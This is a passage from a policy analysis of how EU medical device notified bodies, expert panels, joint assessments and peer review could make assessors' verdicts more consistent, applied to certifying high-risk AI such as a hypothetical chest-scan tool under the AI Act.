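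The European Commission names the notified body beside each published opinion. Four of the six opinions it lists on heart and circulation devices concern assessments by the same body. As with approval rates, this may only reflect which devices that body receives. No such comparison is possible in endocrinology or gastroenterology, for which EMA's *Class III implantable devices and Class IIb medical devices* shows no published opinions.

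### How far could a panel narrow the gap?

In the earlier illustration with ten assessors, one approved 50% of unsafe systems and the other nine approved 5%. Suppose a panel reviews a random 11% of approvals, catches 80% of the mistakes among them, and the assessors always follow its advice. The lenient assessor would then approve 45.6% of unsafe systems and the others 4.6%, so the gap would shrink from 45 percentage points to 41. If the panel reviewed every approval, the rates would be 10% and 1%, a gap of nine points.

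The real panels could do better than a random check because they review novel devices, where assessors probably make more mistakes. Notified bodies may also work more carefully when they know outside specialists could read the result. A published opinion can show every other body what evidence the specialists expect for that type of device, although this works poorly when publication takes nearly two years.

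A panel does much less to prevent false refusals. A notified body that intends to refuse a device has little reason to ask the panel for an opinion first, so the procedure does not help a manufacturer facing an unreasonably strict body.

The BioMed Alliance warns that the panels will also be inconsistent unless they share a method, and it wants the EU to establish a standard framework for the clinical evaluation of high-risk devices. The concern is reasonable because different people sit on the orthopaedic and neurology panels, and "sufficient" evidence is no better defined for them than for notified bodies. EMA could check consistency fairly cheaply by occasionally sending the same file to two groups of experts who don't know about each other. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test.

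Delay is only a modest objection. Certification usually takes more than a year, and the panel adds at most three weeks for most files, at the screening stage, and about two months for the others. A critical opinion can cause a much longer delay if the manufacturer has to run another study, but a panel is meant to cause that delay when the evidence is too thin. As with any second approval, the benefit has to be weighed against patients getting useful devices later.

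Finding enough experts looks harder. The number of files screened quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, and the European Commission has opened a new call for panel members. Fully reviewing every high-risk device would take many more specialists, and the best candidates often have ties to manufacturers because they helped develop or test the devices.

The expert panels' time might be better spent giving advice earlier. In February 2023, EMA began a pilot in which the panels advise manufacturers on their clinical plans before the manufacturers apply for certification. EMA's *Pilot on the Advice from the Expert Panels to Manufacturers* describes it as the first dedicated EU procedure of its kind. The panels had completed 29 consultations by the end of 2025. According to EMA's *Medical device Expert Panels*, participants thought the link between early advice and the panel's later opinion made the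 process more predictable.

A manufacturer that has the panel's advice knows roughly what evidence to collect whichever notified body it chooses, so it gains less from choosing a lenient one. However, participants' satisfaction doesn't show that notified bodies later accepted the evidence the panels recommended.

### What the December 2025 reform would change

The Commission's proposed reform of medical device law, COM(2025) 1023, would give EMA and the panels more tasks but send the panels fewer files to review. The reasons for the reform include "divergent application of legal requirements" by notified bodies and authorities, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*.

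EMA would help national authorities coordinate their work on incident reports, market surveillance, clinical studies and the classification of devices. The Commission would oversee notified bodies more closely and could charge fees for assessing and monitoring them, as well as for scientific advice. It expects the whole reform to save €3.3 billion a year, mostly in administrative costs.

The panels would gain a role in disputes over risk classes. Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), the notified bodies' response to the proposal, says that national authorities with a substantiated disagreement could refer it to a panel. The member state making the decision would have to give the panel's opinion "utmost consideration". This could help with the chest-scan tool, whose class is open to dispute. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* says that panels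 would also decide which devices count as breakthroughs or as treatments for rare conditions, and so qualify for faster review.

At the same time, notified bodies would have to consult the panels only about class III implants, and no longer about class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines. This may have little effect, because 15 of the 16 opinions on EMA's August list concerned class III implants.

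Team-NB is more worried about a wider exemption. A device would be exempt from panel review if a harmonised standard addressed the principles of its clinical evaluation and the notified body confirmed that the manufacturer had followed it. Team-NB points out that a standard with some clinical clauses may not cover every claim a manufacturer makes. The exemption would also let a notified body's own judgement determine whether anyone reviewed its work, and a lenient body might confirm compliance more often than a strict one. The damage should be limited for novel devices, since standards usually take years to cover them, and novelty was the reason for 15 of the 16 opinions.

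Other parts of the reform could make notified bodies differ more. Manufacturers can already rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, which must be used for the same clinical condition. The proposal would accept a "similar" condition. Team-NB expects its members to interpret "similar" differently, citing stents for heart arteries and stents for arteries elsewhere in the body, which can behave differently. This carries some weight because Team-NB, an association of assessors, is conceding that vague wording would make its own members inconsistent.

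The UK government notes that under the proposal, certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, although notified bodies would continue periodic reviews. A lenient first verdict could then last longer. The proposal would also give manufacturers and notified bodies a legal basis for discussions before the manufacturer applies. These discussions should prevent some wasted studies, but they would also make it easier for manufacturers to compare what different bodies demand, which is how assessor shopping is most likely to happen.

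Team-NB wants panels to be able to exchange views with the notified body before giving a negative opinion, and wants anonymised summaries of these exchanges to be public. It also wants notified body employees to be able to sit on panels as individuals, as long as they stay away from devices that their employer has assessed. Current Commission rules on conflicts of interest prevent these employees from sitting on panels.

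The exchange of views is a good idea, because some disagreements must come from misread data. Including employees of notified bodies would also ease the shortage of experts. But these employees would be judging their employers' competitors, and the proposed safeguards don't address that. They could be too harsh on a rival, or too lenient in the hope of similar treatment later.

When Parliament's public health committee backed most of the proposal on 3 December 2026, TÜV-Verband complained that the reform would mean fewer independent checks. In its *Proposal for a Regulation*, the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, supports simplification but wants it to avoid differences between notified bodies. The UK government expected the EU to adopt the law in the second quarter of 2027, which now looks possible only if Parliament and the Council agree quickly.

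### Designing a panel for AI

If an AI panel reviewed notified bodies' reports, as the device panels do, it would cover some biometric systems and AI in certain products. It would miss most software for hiring, education and credit, because the developers assess those systems themselves. A panel for those uses would have to examine the developers' assessments, and there could be far more of those than notified bodies' reports.

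The panel would need to choose files in two ways. It could sensibly pick individual systems for their novelty and possible harm, but to find out whether one notified body is more lenient than another, it would have to re-examine a random sample of each body's approvals.

The sample needn't be huge. Suppose 5% of a careful body's approvals and 20% of a lenient body's are mistakes, and the panel spots every mistake it examines. If the panel re-examines 20 approvals from each body and investigates any body with three or more mistakes, it has a 79% chance of investigating a lenient body and an 8% chance of investigating a careful one. With ten bodies, that means 200 re-examinations. The device panels have given 31 opinions since 2021, so an AI panel would need many more staff, or tests that it could largely automate.

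The panel could realistically automate part of its work if it had the system itself, not just documents about it. The company with the chest-scan tool could deposit an exact copy of the version it submitted, and the panel could run it on scans that neither the company nor any notified body had seen. The panel would have to keep those scans secret and replace them from time to time, or developers could tune their systems to the test. It would also need a rule for updates, because the device reform would let manufacturers get some planned changes approved in advance, so the version in hospitals could soon differ from the one the panel tested.

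The panel's power should depend on what it is judging. Suppose the law required a tool to find 90% of tumours, and it found 86% in the panel's test on 1,000 scans with known tumours. Sampling error would be only about one percentage point, so the shortfall would be hard to dispute. The result could reasonably block a certificate, as an unfavourable laboratory result does for class D tests.

A veto is harder to justify when the question is whether training data are "sufficiently representative". The panel would replace several bodies' judgements with its own, and a mistake would affect the whole market. For such questions, advice with a published reply, as in the device procedure, seems safer, provided publication is prompt. Developers would need a right of appeal in both cases.

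### Could the AI Act's own experts do the job?

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, mainly to help the AI Office supervise general-purpose AI models. The experts can warn the Office about serious risks from these models, help develop ways of evaluating them, and support market surveillance authorities that ask for help. Their tasks under the Article don't include reviewing a notified body's assessment before the body issues a certificate.

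The panel would be most useful for high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, because the Commission will already choose the notified body for most of those that need one. The Commission could try a review by the scientific panel for these systems first. However, this would involve only a few systems, and the notified body would not have to follow the experts' advice unless the law changed.

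Article 84 of the Act also requires the Commission to designate one or more *Union AI testing support structures*, which carry out tests and give technical advice to authorities. They could rerun a notified body's tests on systems already on sale, and a market surveillance authority could act on the results. This would be a check on lenient assessors, but only after people had started using the systems.

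The EU also helps fund *testing and experimentation facilities*, including a network for healthcare, where developers can try out AI in realistic conditions. According to a recital of the Act, these facilities can support notified bodies as well as developers. They have useful equipment and could run the shared scan test, but a facility that had helped a company improve its tool shouldn't then judge that tool for the panel.

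Most of the components of a central panel therefore exist, but no institution has the legal power to combine them before a system goes on sale. The EU would have to amend the Act to require notified bodies to send their files to the panel, require developers to provide a working copy of the system, and specify which test results could block a certificate. If the Act stops covering medical devices, including the chest-scan tool would take a similar amendment to the MDR, because the device panels don't review this kind of diagnostic software or the notified body's report on it.

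## Do joint audits of assessors work?

Joint audits have made notified bodies correct faults and have probably helped push out some weak bodies. But there is little sign that the audits have made the remaining bodies' verdicts more alike.

In a *joint assessment*, the national authority that designated a notified body inspects that body together with specialists from the European Commission and other countries. The team examines the organisation, including its staff, its procedures for reviewing files and its independence, whereas the expert panels read what a notified body has written about one device.

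### Inside a joint assessment

A testing company that wants to start certifying medical devices, including software like the chest-scan tool, applies to the designating authority in its own country and lists the types of device it wants to assess. The authority reviews the application and sends a preliminary report to the Commission, which proposes a joint team. *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) sets out the full procedure. It is guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of representatives of all the member states and chaired by the Commission.

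The team usually has four members, two from the Commission and two from the authorities of other countries. They have 90 days to read the application, including the company's quality manual, its rules on staff qualifications and its procedures for assessing devices. They then visit the company for about 40 hours, led by the national authority. Some of the group review the company's organisation and procedures, while the others read personnel files, where they can check whether the person who would review image-recognition software knows enough about it.

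Joint teams also look for conflicts of interest. MDCG's *Questions and answers* (2025) covers issues that came up in joint assessments, such as bonuses. A notified body may not link pay to the result of an assessment. Even a bonus for meeting general targets can be a problem if it indirectly rewards approvals, so the guidance tells joint teams to sample pay agreements at different levels, up to the head of the organisation.

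The company can't accept applications under the MDR until it is designated, so the team can't watch it assess a device under the new law and can only judge whether it seems able to do the work. The national authority is supposed to observe real audits later and check a sample of the company's file reviews. A joint team returns three years after designation and every four years after that.

The inspectors record each breach of the law they find as a *non-compliance* and grade it, for example as major or minor. The company must correct the more serious ones before it can be designated, while the authority may check the others afterwards. A company with too few qualified reviewers, for instance, must hire more before designation, but it can show later that the new staff do good work.

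When the national authority and the visitors read the law differently, they discuss it away from the company's staff, and the joint team's report records any remaining disagreement. The company then has up to three months to propose corrections, explain what caused each fault and say how it will check that the corrections work. Both the authority and the joint team review this plan, often more than once.

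The national designating authority makes the final decision. The joint team gives an opinion and MDCG makes a recommendation, which the authority must consider but may reject if it gives reasons. Other countries then have 28 days to object. Even after an objection, the country can confirm its decision, and the Commission will publish the designation. An authority can therefore designate a body that everyone else thinks is unready, though all its counterparts would know.

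### From voluntary visits to a legal duty

Joint inspections began in January 2013 under a voluntary agreement, after the PIP breast implant scandal. According to the European Commission, teams had carried out 25 inspections in 23 countries by November 2014. The Commission said the assessors' performance had improved during this period, but it was judging a programme it had helped to run.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 920/2013 introduced clearer binding rules on designating and monitoring device assessors in September 2013. Voluntary and mandatory inspections then ran side by side for a time. FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices* reports that five mandatory assessments had taken place by April 2014 and that one led to a negative decision. Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the negative decision shows that an assessor could fail.

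The MDR kept joint assessments and required every existing body to apply again. *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process* (2020) lists 66 applications by 7 December 2020, 50 for medical devices and 16 for diagnostic tests. Applicants had withdrawn four. The overview lists 23 designations and no refusals. Five of the 49 existing device bodies had not applied, and some of them may have avoided a refusal that way.

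The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that bodies had obtained 92% of the medical device codes they applied for. Most of the faults that inspectors recorded concerned the bodies' procedures or their resources, such as qualified staff. Joint assessment under the MDR therefore seems to work mainly by making bodies fix problems, and only occasionally by rejecting them.

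The number of faults varied greatly between countries. Some countries may have weaker notified bodies, but some designating authorities may also record faults that others let pass. Joint teams should reduce this difference between authorities because the Commission's inspectors visit bodies in many countries. Joint teams can't remove it entirely while each national authority leads the visit and draws up the final list of faults.

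### Are fewer bodies more consistent?

The number of device assessors fell by more than a third between 2012 and 2020 and has hardly changed since.

| Date | Bodies | Designated under |
|---|---:|---|
| 2012 | 78 | Old directives |
| October 2016 | 60 | Old directives |
| December 2020 | 49 (without Turkey) | Old directives |
| December 2020 | 18 | MDR |
| June 2025 | 50 | MDR |
| October 2025 | 51 | MDR |

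Six of the 51 had no designation under the directives, so at most 45 of the 78 bodies from 2012 remain. At least 33 have closed, merged, given up device work or failed to gain a new designation. Britain's departure from the EU also removed the British ones.

It is hard to say how many of these losses joint inspections caused. In *Access to Notified Bodies Research and Market Engagement 2016*, a report for Scotland's economic development agency, Hagerty, Howell and Lindsay (2016) interviewed four of the five British notified bodies. The report describes a decline that began in the early 2000s, long before the first joint visit. A body could lose the right to assess a type of device if too many of its specialist auditors left. The interviewees said that bodies more often dropped product types because the work didn't pay.

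When that happened, the body's clients had to find another assessor. Most of the bodies interviewed thought this was the main reason manufacturers switched, so a change of assessor is weak evidence of assessor shopping. They also said that the few clients who left by choice often left over price or a bad experience, such as failing to get approval. This is about as close as the evidence comes to notified bodies saying that manufacturers go elsewhere after a refusal, and it comes from only four interviews.

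A fall in the number of assessors doesn't mean that the system has become more consistent, because consistency improves only if the assessors that leave are unusual. In the earlier illustration with ten assessors, if the lenient one loses its designation, the remaining nine each wrongly approve 5% of unsafe systems. If a strict one leaves instead because the work is unprofitable, the lenient one remains, and the average rate of wrong approvals rises from 9.5% to 10%.

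Manufacturers don't seem to have noticed an improvement. In the European Commission's evaluation, they and other businesses were more likely to disagree than agree that notified bodies' work had become more harmonised than under the directives. They may partly be complaining about stricter rules, but the Commission reached a similar conclusion and blamed differing interpretations of the law and uneven supervision by national authorities.

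The fall in reported disputes over device classification looks more encouraging. National authorities in nine countries reported 23 decisions on such disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies under the MDR, compared with 167 reported by 11 countries under the directives between 2014 and 2021. The European Commission warns against drawing strong conclusions from falling numbers, because manufacturers may avoid disputes for other reasons, such as cost. A manufacturer that has waited a year for an assessor may also prefer not to argue with it.

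Joint teams could collect much better evidence during their visits. They could give each body the same practice file, with several known flaws, and record which flaws its reviewers found and whether they would approve the device. Repeating the exercise with a new file at the next visit would show whether the differences between bodies had narrowed. The team would need to keep the file secret, and bodies might take more care than usual with a file they knew was a test, but the results would still be more informative than another survey of manufacturers.

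Bodies gained their MDR designations in different years, so their repeat inspections also fall in different years. Researchers could also use this timing to check whether devices certified soon after an inspection have fewer serious incidents than similar devices certified just before one. This would require public data linking incidents to certificates and the bodies that issued them.

### Slow designations and repeated extensions

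Designation under the MDR has taken an average of 1,041 days, nearly three years. The most recent bodies to finish took 745 days, according to the European Commission.

The joint visit itself causes little of this delay. The two slowest steps come afterwards, and the joint team takes part in neither. Checking on site that the body had carried out its corrections took a median of 245 days, and another 197 days passed between the joint team's opinion on the correction plan and the national decision. But the joint team's inspection helps to produce the list of faults to be corrected and checked, so a system without joint teams might have been faster because it found fewer faults. Translation also adds time. According to MDCG's guidance, an official translation of a correction plan can take two or three months.

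Capacity was already under pressure before the MDR. Two of the four British bodies that Hagerty and colleagues interviewed in 2016 were not taking new clients. Auditors were hard to recruit because the job involved constant travel, and contracts often stopped them from moving to a competitor. Unannounced audits now needed two auditors instead of one.

In December 2020, less than six months before the MDR began to apply, only 18 bodies could issue certificates under it. The EU had already postponed the start by a year because of COVID-19. Manufacturers could originally keep selling devices approved under the directives until May 2024. The EU has since extended that deadline, with conditions, to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones.

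These extensions kept useful devices available, but they also kept approvals from the old system valid for longer. A device certified by a weak body in 2019 could still be on sale in 2027 without passing a full assessment under the MDR. Strict checks on new assessors improve safety less if they cause delays that leave patients with products approved by the old assessors.

The backlog has eased for medical devices. The European Commission finds that notified bodies have about as much capacity as they had under the directives, and manufacturers no longer see capacity as a main problem. Adding a new field is still slow, because a body that wants to assess more types of device has to repeat the whole designation process. Only three of nine such requests had been completed by the time of the evaluation. This matters for AI because an established body may want to add specialists in a technology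 it has never assessed.

### Uniform procedures from 2027

The Commission has also tried to make notified bodies work more alike by writing detailed rules for them. It published a draft on 12 December 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026) and adopted the final version on 4 May 2026. The main rules apply from 25 February 2027 (Van Garsse, *New Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977 on Uniform Requirements for Conformity Assessment*, 2026).

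*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) says that notified bodies' practices "diverge significantly" on quotations, deadlines and the renewal of certificates. Some bodies check only a few documents before renewing a certificate, while others repeat nearly the whole original assessment. The regulation specifies what information to examine at renewal and sets time limits for new applications.

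| Stage | Longest time the notified body may take |
|---|---:|
| Reviewing a complete application and signing the contract | 30 days |
| Auditing the quality system | 120 days |
| Assessing the product's file | 90 days |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days |

The audit and the file assessment normally run in parallel, so the limits allow 140 days from contract to certificate. The body can stop the clock up to four times in each stage while it waits for the manufacturer, and it can also do so while it waits for an expert panel. Notified bodies estimated in their survey that they were responsible for 44% of the time, or about 200 days for a certificate that takes 15 months. The new limits could therefore save a typical manufacturer around two months, as long as bodies don't stop the clock more often.

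A body must also give a cost estimate with a breakdown, warn the manufacturer before raising it by more than 10%, and publish reports on how its actual times and costs compare with its estimates. It may not refuse a certificate just because time has run out.

This should make the process more predictable, but each body still has to judge the evidence itself, which is the hardest part. Two bodies could both finish reviewing the chest-scan tool in 90 days and still disagree about whether 86% accuracy on older scanners is good enough. The published reports will let manufacturers compare bodies on speed and price, but not on how carefully they review evidence. A body that loses clients because it is slow might hire more reviewers, or it might speed up by asking manufacturers fewer questions.

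Some newer guidance deals more directly with assessors' judgement. RAPS's *MDCG guidance addresses NB assessments of technical documentation under MDR* reports that MDCG has set out what a notified body must include in its report on a manufacturer's technical file. If every report covers the same points, joint teams and national authorities can compare notified bodies' reasoning more easily. Outsiders still can't make that comparison because the reports are mostly confidential.

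### One audit for several regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system by an auditing organisation that their regulators have jointly approved. The EU is only an observer, but 13 of its notified bodies also work as auditing organisations, and notified bodies have issued more than 1,600 EU device and diagnostic certificates after combined audits, according to the European Commission.

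Auditors in the program grade each fault from 1 to 5 by a fixed formula. A fault in an area with only an indirect effect on the product, such as staff training, starts at 1. A fault in an area with a direct effect, such as design or production, starts at 3. The auditor adds a point if the fault has come up before, another if the manufacturer has no written procedure for the task, and another if a defective device has left the factory. A fault that totals 6 points is graded 5.

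Suppose two auditors find that the chest-scan company released an update without testing it properly. If the company had a written procedure and this was the first such fault, both would start at grade 3. If the update was defective and reached hospitals, both would raise the grade to 4. By contrast, under the MDR's procedure for inspecting notified bodies, the inspectors have to agree case by case whether a fault is major or minor.

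A formula like this makes grades more consistent once auditors have found a fault, but it doesn't help them find it. An auditor who never looks at the company's release records won't record any faults in them. To check for such omissions, the regulators also send their own staff to watch the auditing organisations at work. These *witnessed audits* fill a gap left by a first designation under the MDR, when a new body has not yet done any MDR audits to watch. But auditors probably take more care than usual when they know a regulator is watching.

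There appears to be no published study in which two of these organisations audited the same factory independently, so the program's effect on consistency is uncertain. The program also covers quality systems but not the clinical evidence for a product, where notified bodies have the most room to disagree. Simmons & Simmons report that the EU would take an active part in the program under the Commission's wider device reform. That should save manufacturers some duplicate audits.

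### Does the AI Act require joint assessments?

The AI Act has no joint assessment of its own. A country's notifying authority examines a body applying to become an assessor and then notifies the Commission and the other countries, which may object. The 2026 amendments changed several of the articles on designation but did not add an inspection by a joint team.

| | Medical devices (MDR) | AI Act |
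|---|---|---|
| Who examines the applicant | National authority with a joint team | National authority |
| Recommendation from a group of member states | Yes | Not required |
| Time for other countries to object | 28 days | Two weeks or two months |
| Who settles an objection | The designating country can confirm its decision | The Commission decides |

The shorter period under the AI Act applies when the applicant has a certificate from its national accreditation body, which checks the competence of testing organisations. The AI Act is stronger than the MDR at the end of the process, because the Commission can overrule the country that made the designation. The Commission can also investigate later if it has reason to doubt a body's competence. But other countries will have to use documents to decide whether to object, without having met the applicant's staff.

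The amendments' main addition is a *single application*, which lets an organisation that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law in Section A of Annex I apply once and go through one assessment. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council supported this but Parliament had deleted it from its version. The final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows it only where the product law itself provides for such a procedure. The MDR, which dates from 2017, does not appear to contain one yet.

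If the MDR gains such a procedure, joint teams could check AI expertise as well. The unified assessment must build on the product law's existing procedures and meet both laws' requirements for notified bodies, so it could not simply drop the MDR's joint assessment. A team inspecting the chest-scan company's notified body could also check its AI specialists during the same visit. This would depend on medical devices staying in Section A.

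The amendments also remove some checks. A body designated under several product laws, such as those for toys and medical devices, needs to apply only once under the AI Act and would not have to prove its knowledge of AI separately for each law. This saves effort, and the codes for different kinds of AI still limit what the body may assess. But knowing how to test speech recognition in a toy does little to prepare a body to judge whether the same technology is safe in a medical device, and an authority that mostly deals with toys might not ask whether the body can do this.

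No product law will cover organisations that assess only biometric systems, so they will not be jointly assessed. The main safeguard against a lax authority will be that another country or the Commission can object. For the biometric systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission will also be able to immediately take work away from a body that does it badly.

Adding joint assessments for these organisations now could repeat the MDR's delays. A body that applied in December 2026 and took as long as the latest device bodies would be designated in December 2028, a year after the duties for biometric systems begin.

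## Does peer review make assessors more consistent?

Peer review seems to have made restaurant inspectors around Seattle more consistent in a randomised trial, the best available test of the question. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial with notified bodies, which compete for clients and have to keep their files confidential. Sending every assessor the same invented test files may suit notified bodies better than peer review.

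### Restaurant inspectors in pairs

Food inspectors at the health department for Seattle and King County cover about 11,000 businesses. The department was planning to post ratings in restaurant windows, but many staff doubted that inspections were consistent enough for that. Becky Elias, who managed the food programme, told Stanford Lawyer that she called Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who had written about the problem. They designed the trial together.

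*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes an experiment in which half the inspectors were randomly assigned to peer review for about four months. Each spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading, and they scored each restaurant separately before comparing their answers. They worked outside both inspectors' usual areas (Elias, 2017, *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*). The other half carried on as before.

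In 60% of the joint inspections, the two inspectors cited major items differently despite seeing the same kitchen at the same time. For example, one pair watched a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. The inspectors generally agreed about the risks but recorded them differently, according to *Two heads are better than one* (2016), a post on the department's own blog, Public Health Insider.

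The 60% figure sounds worse than it is, because the inspection form lists 52 possible violations. If two inspectors had a 2% chance of disagreeing on each violation, independent of the others, 65% of inspections would include at least one disagreement. The figure also isn't comparable to a rate of split verdicts between notified bodies, because the closest equivalent to a refusal is closing a restaurant, which happens in about 1% of inspections.

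The department used the differences to find out which rules confused people, and the peer review group discussed those rules every week. One of Elias's exercises covers a rule that lets kitchens keep food at room temperature for up to four hours under certain conditions. In one scenario, a school puts canned beans from a cupboard into a salad bar and throws away the leftovers an hour later. That is a violation, because the food has to start at the right temperature, and the inspector has no discretion. In another, a kitchen has labelled its cooked meat correctly but can't find its written procedures. The first time this happens, the inspector may pass the kitchen and check again at the next visit.

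### How much more consistent did they become?

Ho compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by the two groups, because joint inspections can't show whether peer review changed how inspectors worked alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17–19% more violations. In an essay on the Stanford Law School website, Ho and Elias explain that the increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited violations before. Those inspectors began citing violations at rates closer to their stricter colleagues', so the differences between inspectors shrank.

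This measures consistency only indirectly, because solo inspectors visit different restaurants and their scores would vary even if they all applied the same standard. The control group helps account for this, but the precision of the estimate depends on the number of inspectors, which was far smaller than the number of inspections. Ho writes only that peer review "appeared to decrease variability". The evidence that inspectors cited more violations is stronger.

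*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that considerable differences between inspectors remained. *Improving the reliability of food safety disclosure* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) used data from 2012 to 2015 to compare inspectors' average scores before and after the county moved them to new areas. Lenient inspectors mostly stayed lenient. The county therefore averages up to four inspections and grades each restaurant against others in the same postcode area, which usually have the same inspector.

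That correction would not work for notified bodies, because their clients choose them.

Elias estimates that peer review raised the time each inspector spent on training and development from 145 to 189 hours a year, or from 7% to 9% of working time. The county has since extended peer review to all inspectors, who now do it every month or two.

### Why did it work?

Both inspectors saw the same kitchen, so differences between restaurants couldn't explain their disagreements. They wrote down their answers before talking, so neither could simply defer to the other. The department then clarified the rules that had caused the most trouble, instead of training everyone on every rule.

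Inspectors also learned practical skills from one another. One experienced inspector asked delis to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looked clean but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak the year before. Colleagues who copied this would find more violations without changing their standards.

The trial tested all of this as a package, so it can't show which part mattered most. Clear paperwork alone probably wasn't enough. The same department had put half its inspection items on a checklist in 2005, and Ho, Sherman and Wyman found no detectable effect on inspectors in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*

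Comments from outsiders seem to help less than working side by side. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports an experiment in which 336 scientists commented on US patent applications. Patent examiners then searched the scientific literature more and granted fewer applications at the first decision, but the effects were weaker and the costs higher than earlier writing had suggested.

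### Would it work between competing companies?

King County's lenient inspectors became stricter, but all the county's inspectors worked for one department and had no clients to lose. Notified bodies compete for clients, so they might converge on leniency instead. One that discovers a competitor is asking for less evidence might lower its own demands to avoid losing business.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. A file on the chest-scan tool contains its manufacturer's trade secrets, and the manufacturer may not want a second company to read it. Reviewers may also be reluctant to admit mistakes in front of a competitor.

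National authorities could avoid this problem. According to *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, the MDR already requires them to review notified bodies' assessments of clinical evidence. If the law let them share the file, two authorities could score the same assessment separately and compare their answers. But they would be reviewing a notified body's finished work, so they might miss flaws they would have found by starting from the manufacturer's evidence.

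Public agencies can share files more easily. *The African Medicines Agency* describes a scheme in which six East African medicines regulators divided the work. For each application, one regulator did the full assessment and sent its findings to the others for "concurrence". This saves a lot of effort, but like the EU's procedures for medicines, it probably hides some disagreement.

### Peer review in European law

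European law mostly uses peer review among the authorities that supervise assessors. Article 48 of the MDR, *Peer review and exchange of experience*, requires designating authorities to take part in a peer review every third year, normally alongside a joint assessment. The Commission must publish a yearly summary.

National accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under Regulation (EC) No 765/2008. Authorities in other countries must recognise accreditation certificates issued by bodies that pass this review. Under the AI Act, an accreditation certificate also shortens the time other countries have to object to a new notified body.

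The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 requires national certification authorities to review one another at least every five years. Under the EU's certification scheme for IT products, organisations that issue certificates at the highest security level must also undergo peer assessment. This peer assessment is the closest European precedent for notified bodies reviewing one another.

No published study appears to have examined whether any of these reviews made assessors' verdicts more alike. For medical devices, the reviews probably affect verdicts only weakly. An authority might learn from its peers to check more of a notified body's files, but verdicts would change only if the notified body then changed how it judges evidence.

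### What can the AI Act's coordination group do?

Article 38 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up a group of notified bodies that assess high-risk AI. Each national authority must make sure its notified bodies take part, directly or through representatives. The Article also provides for the authorities to exchange knowledge. It does not require anyone to review a notified body's verdicts.

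The group could still be useful. Its members could discuss how much worse a chest-scan tool may perform on older scanners before they would refuse it, without revealing whose tool raised the question. But even if they agreed on an answer, the group couldn't force a member to follow it.

Experience with medical devices suggests that this weakness is serious. Under the old directives, national authorities tried to coordinate through voluntary groups and non-binding guidance, which the European Commission concluded were not suitable for ensuring a high level of patient safety. The AI Act fixes only part of the problem, by making participation compulsory.

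The MDR also created a coordination group for notified bodies, but in 2026 the European Commission found that their practices still diverged significantly. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would strengthen that group and have it report directly to the MDCG, the group of national authorities. Notified bodies could then take disputed questions to the people who write the official guidance. The AI group would benefit from a similar link.

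### Specialist communities

The BioMed Alliance wants to organise reviewers into communities by medical field. Each community would include reviewers from notified bodies, staff from national authorities and members of the expert panels. It would be responsible for high-risk devices in its field, agree on common approaches and publish its decisions. Where no common specifications exist, it would also advise manufacturers on what evidence to collect, and a general version of that advice would be available to makers of similar devices.

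A community for AI in radiology could settle questions that a general group would struggle with, such as how many scans from each type of scanner a test should include. Publishing its answers would help even notified bodies that had not taken part. It would also reduce the secrecy that makes verdicts hard to predict, without requiring anyone to publish a manufacturer's file.

The main risk, as with the expert panels, is that a small field has few experts without ties to manufacturers. The BioMed Alliance also suggests assigning very rare devices to a single expert or one small team. That would make the verdicts more consistent, but mainly because no other expert or team would be assessing those devices.

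### One test file and twenty assessors

Laboratories check their work through *proficiency testing*, in which a coordinator sends all of them samples whose contents only the coordinator knows. *Challenges in Drug Surveillance* describes a test of four services that identify new recreational drugs. The coordinator confirmed what was in 20 samples, then sent them out under code numbers. Each service had to treat them like any other sample and use its own methods. Afterwards, they all met to discuss the results.

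The practice file suggested earlier for joint inspections could work the same way. If the coordinator invented the company and its technical file, no real manufacturer's secrets would be at risk. Proficiency testing seems to be rare for software. *Quantitative Metrics for Performance Monitoring of Software Code Analysis Accredited Testing Laboratories* found no adequately reported method for it, although the search was limited. Digital forensics institutions have more experience with it. According to *Review of the accreditation of digital forensics in China*, 105 institutions joined one international programme in 2017, but only 80 returned results. Participation by notified bodies should be compulsory, because those with the most to hide would be the most likely to drop out.

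Suppose a coordinator sends 20 assessors a file on an invented chest-scan tool with ten serious faults. One is that scans from the same patients appear in both the training and test data, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is. Another is that the company has left out its results on older scanners.

An approval or refusal alone from each assessor would reveal little. If six of 20 assessors approve the tool, those six may be lenient, or each of the 20 may have had a 30% chance of approving it. The number of faults each assessor finds is much more informative.

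Suppose the assessors find seven of the ten faults on average. If they are all equally thorough and find each fault independently, chance alone should give their scores a variance of about 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1, and more than nine in ten assessors would find between five and nine faults. If the actual variance is 6.3, with some assessors finding only two or three faults and others finding all ten, chance explains only a third of that variance.

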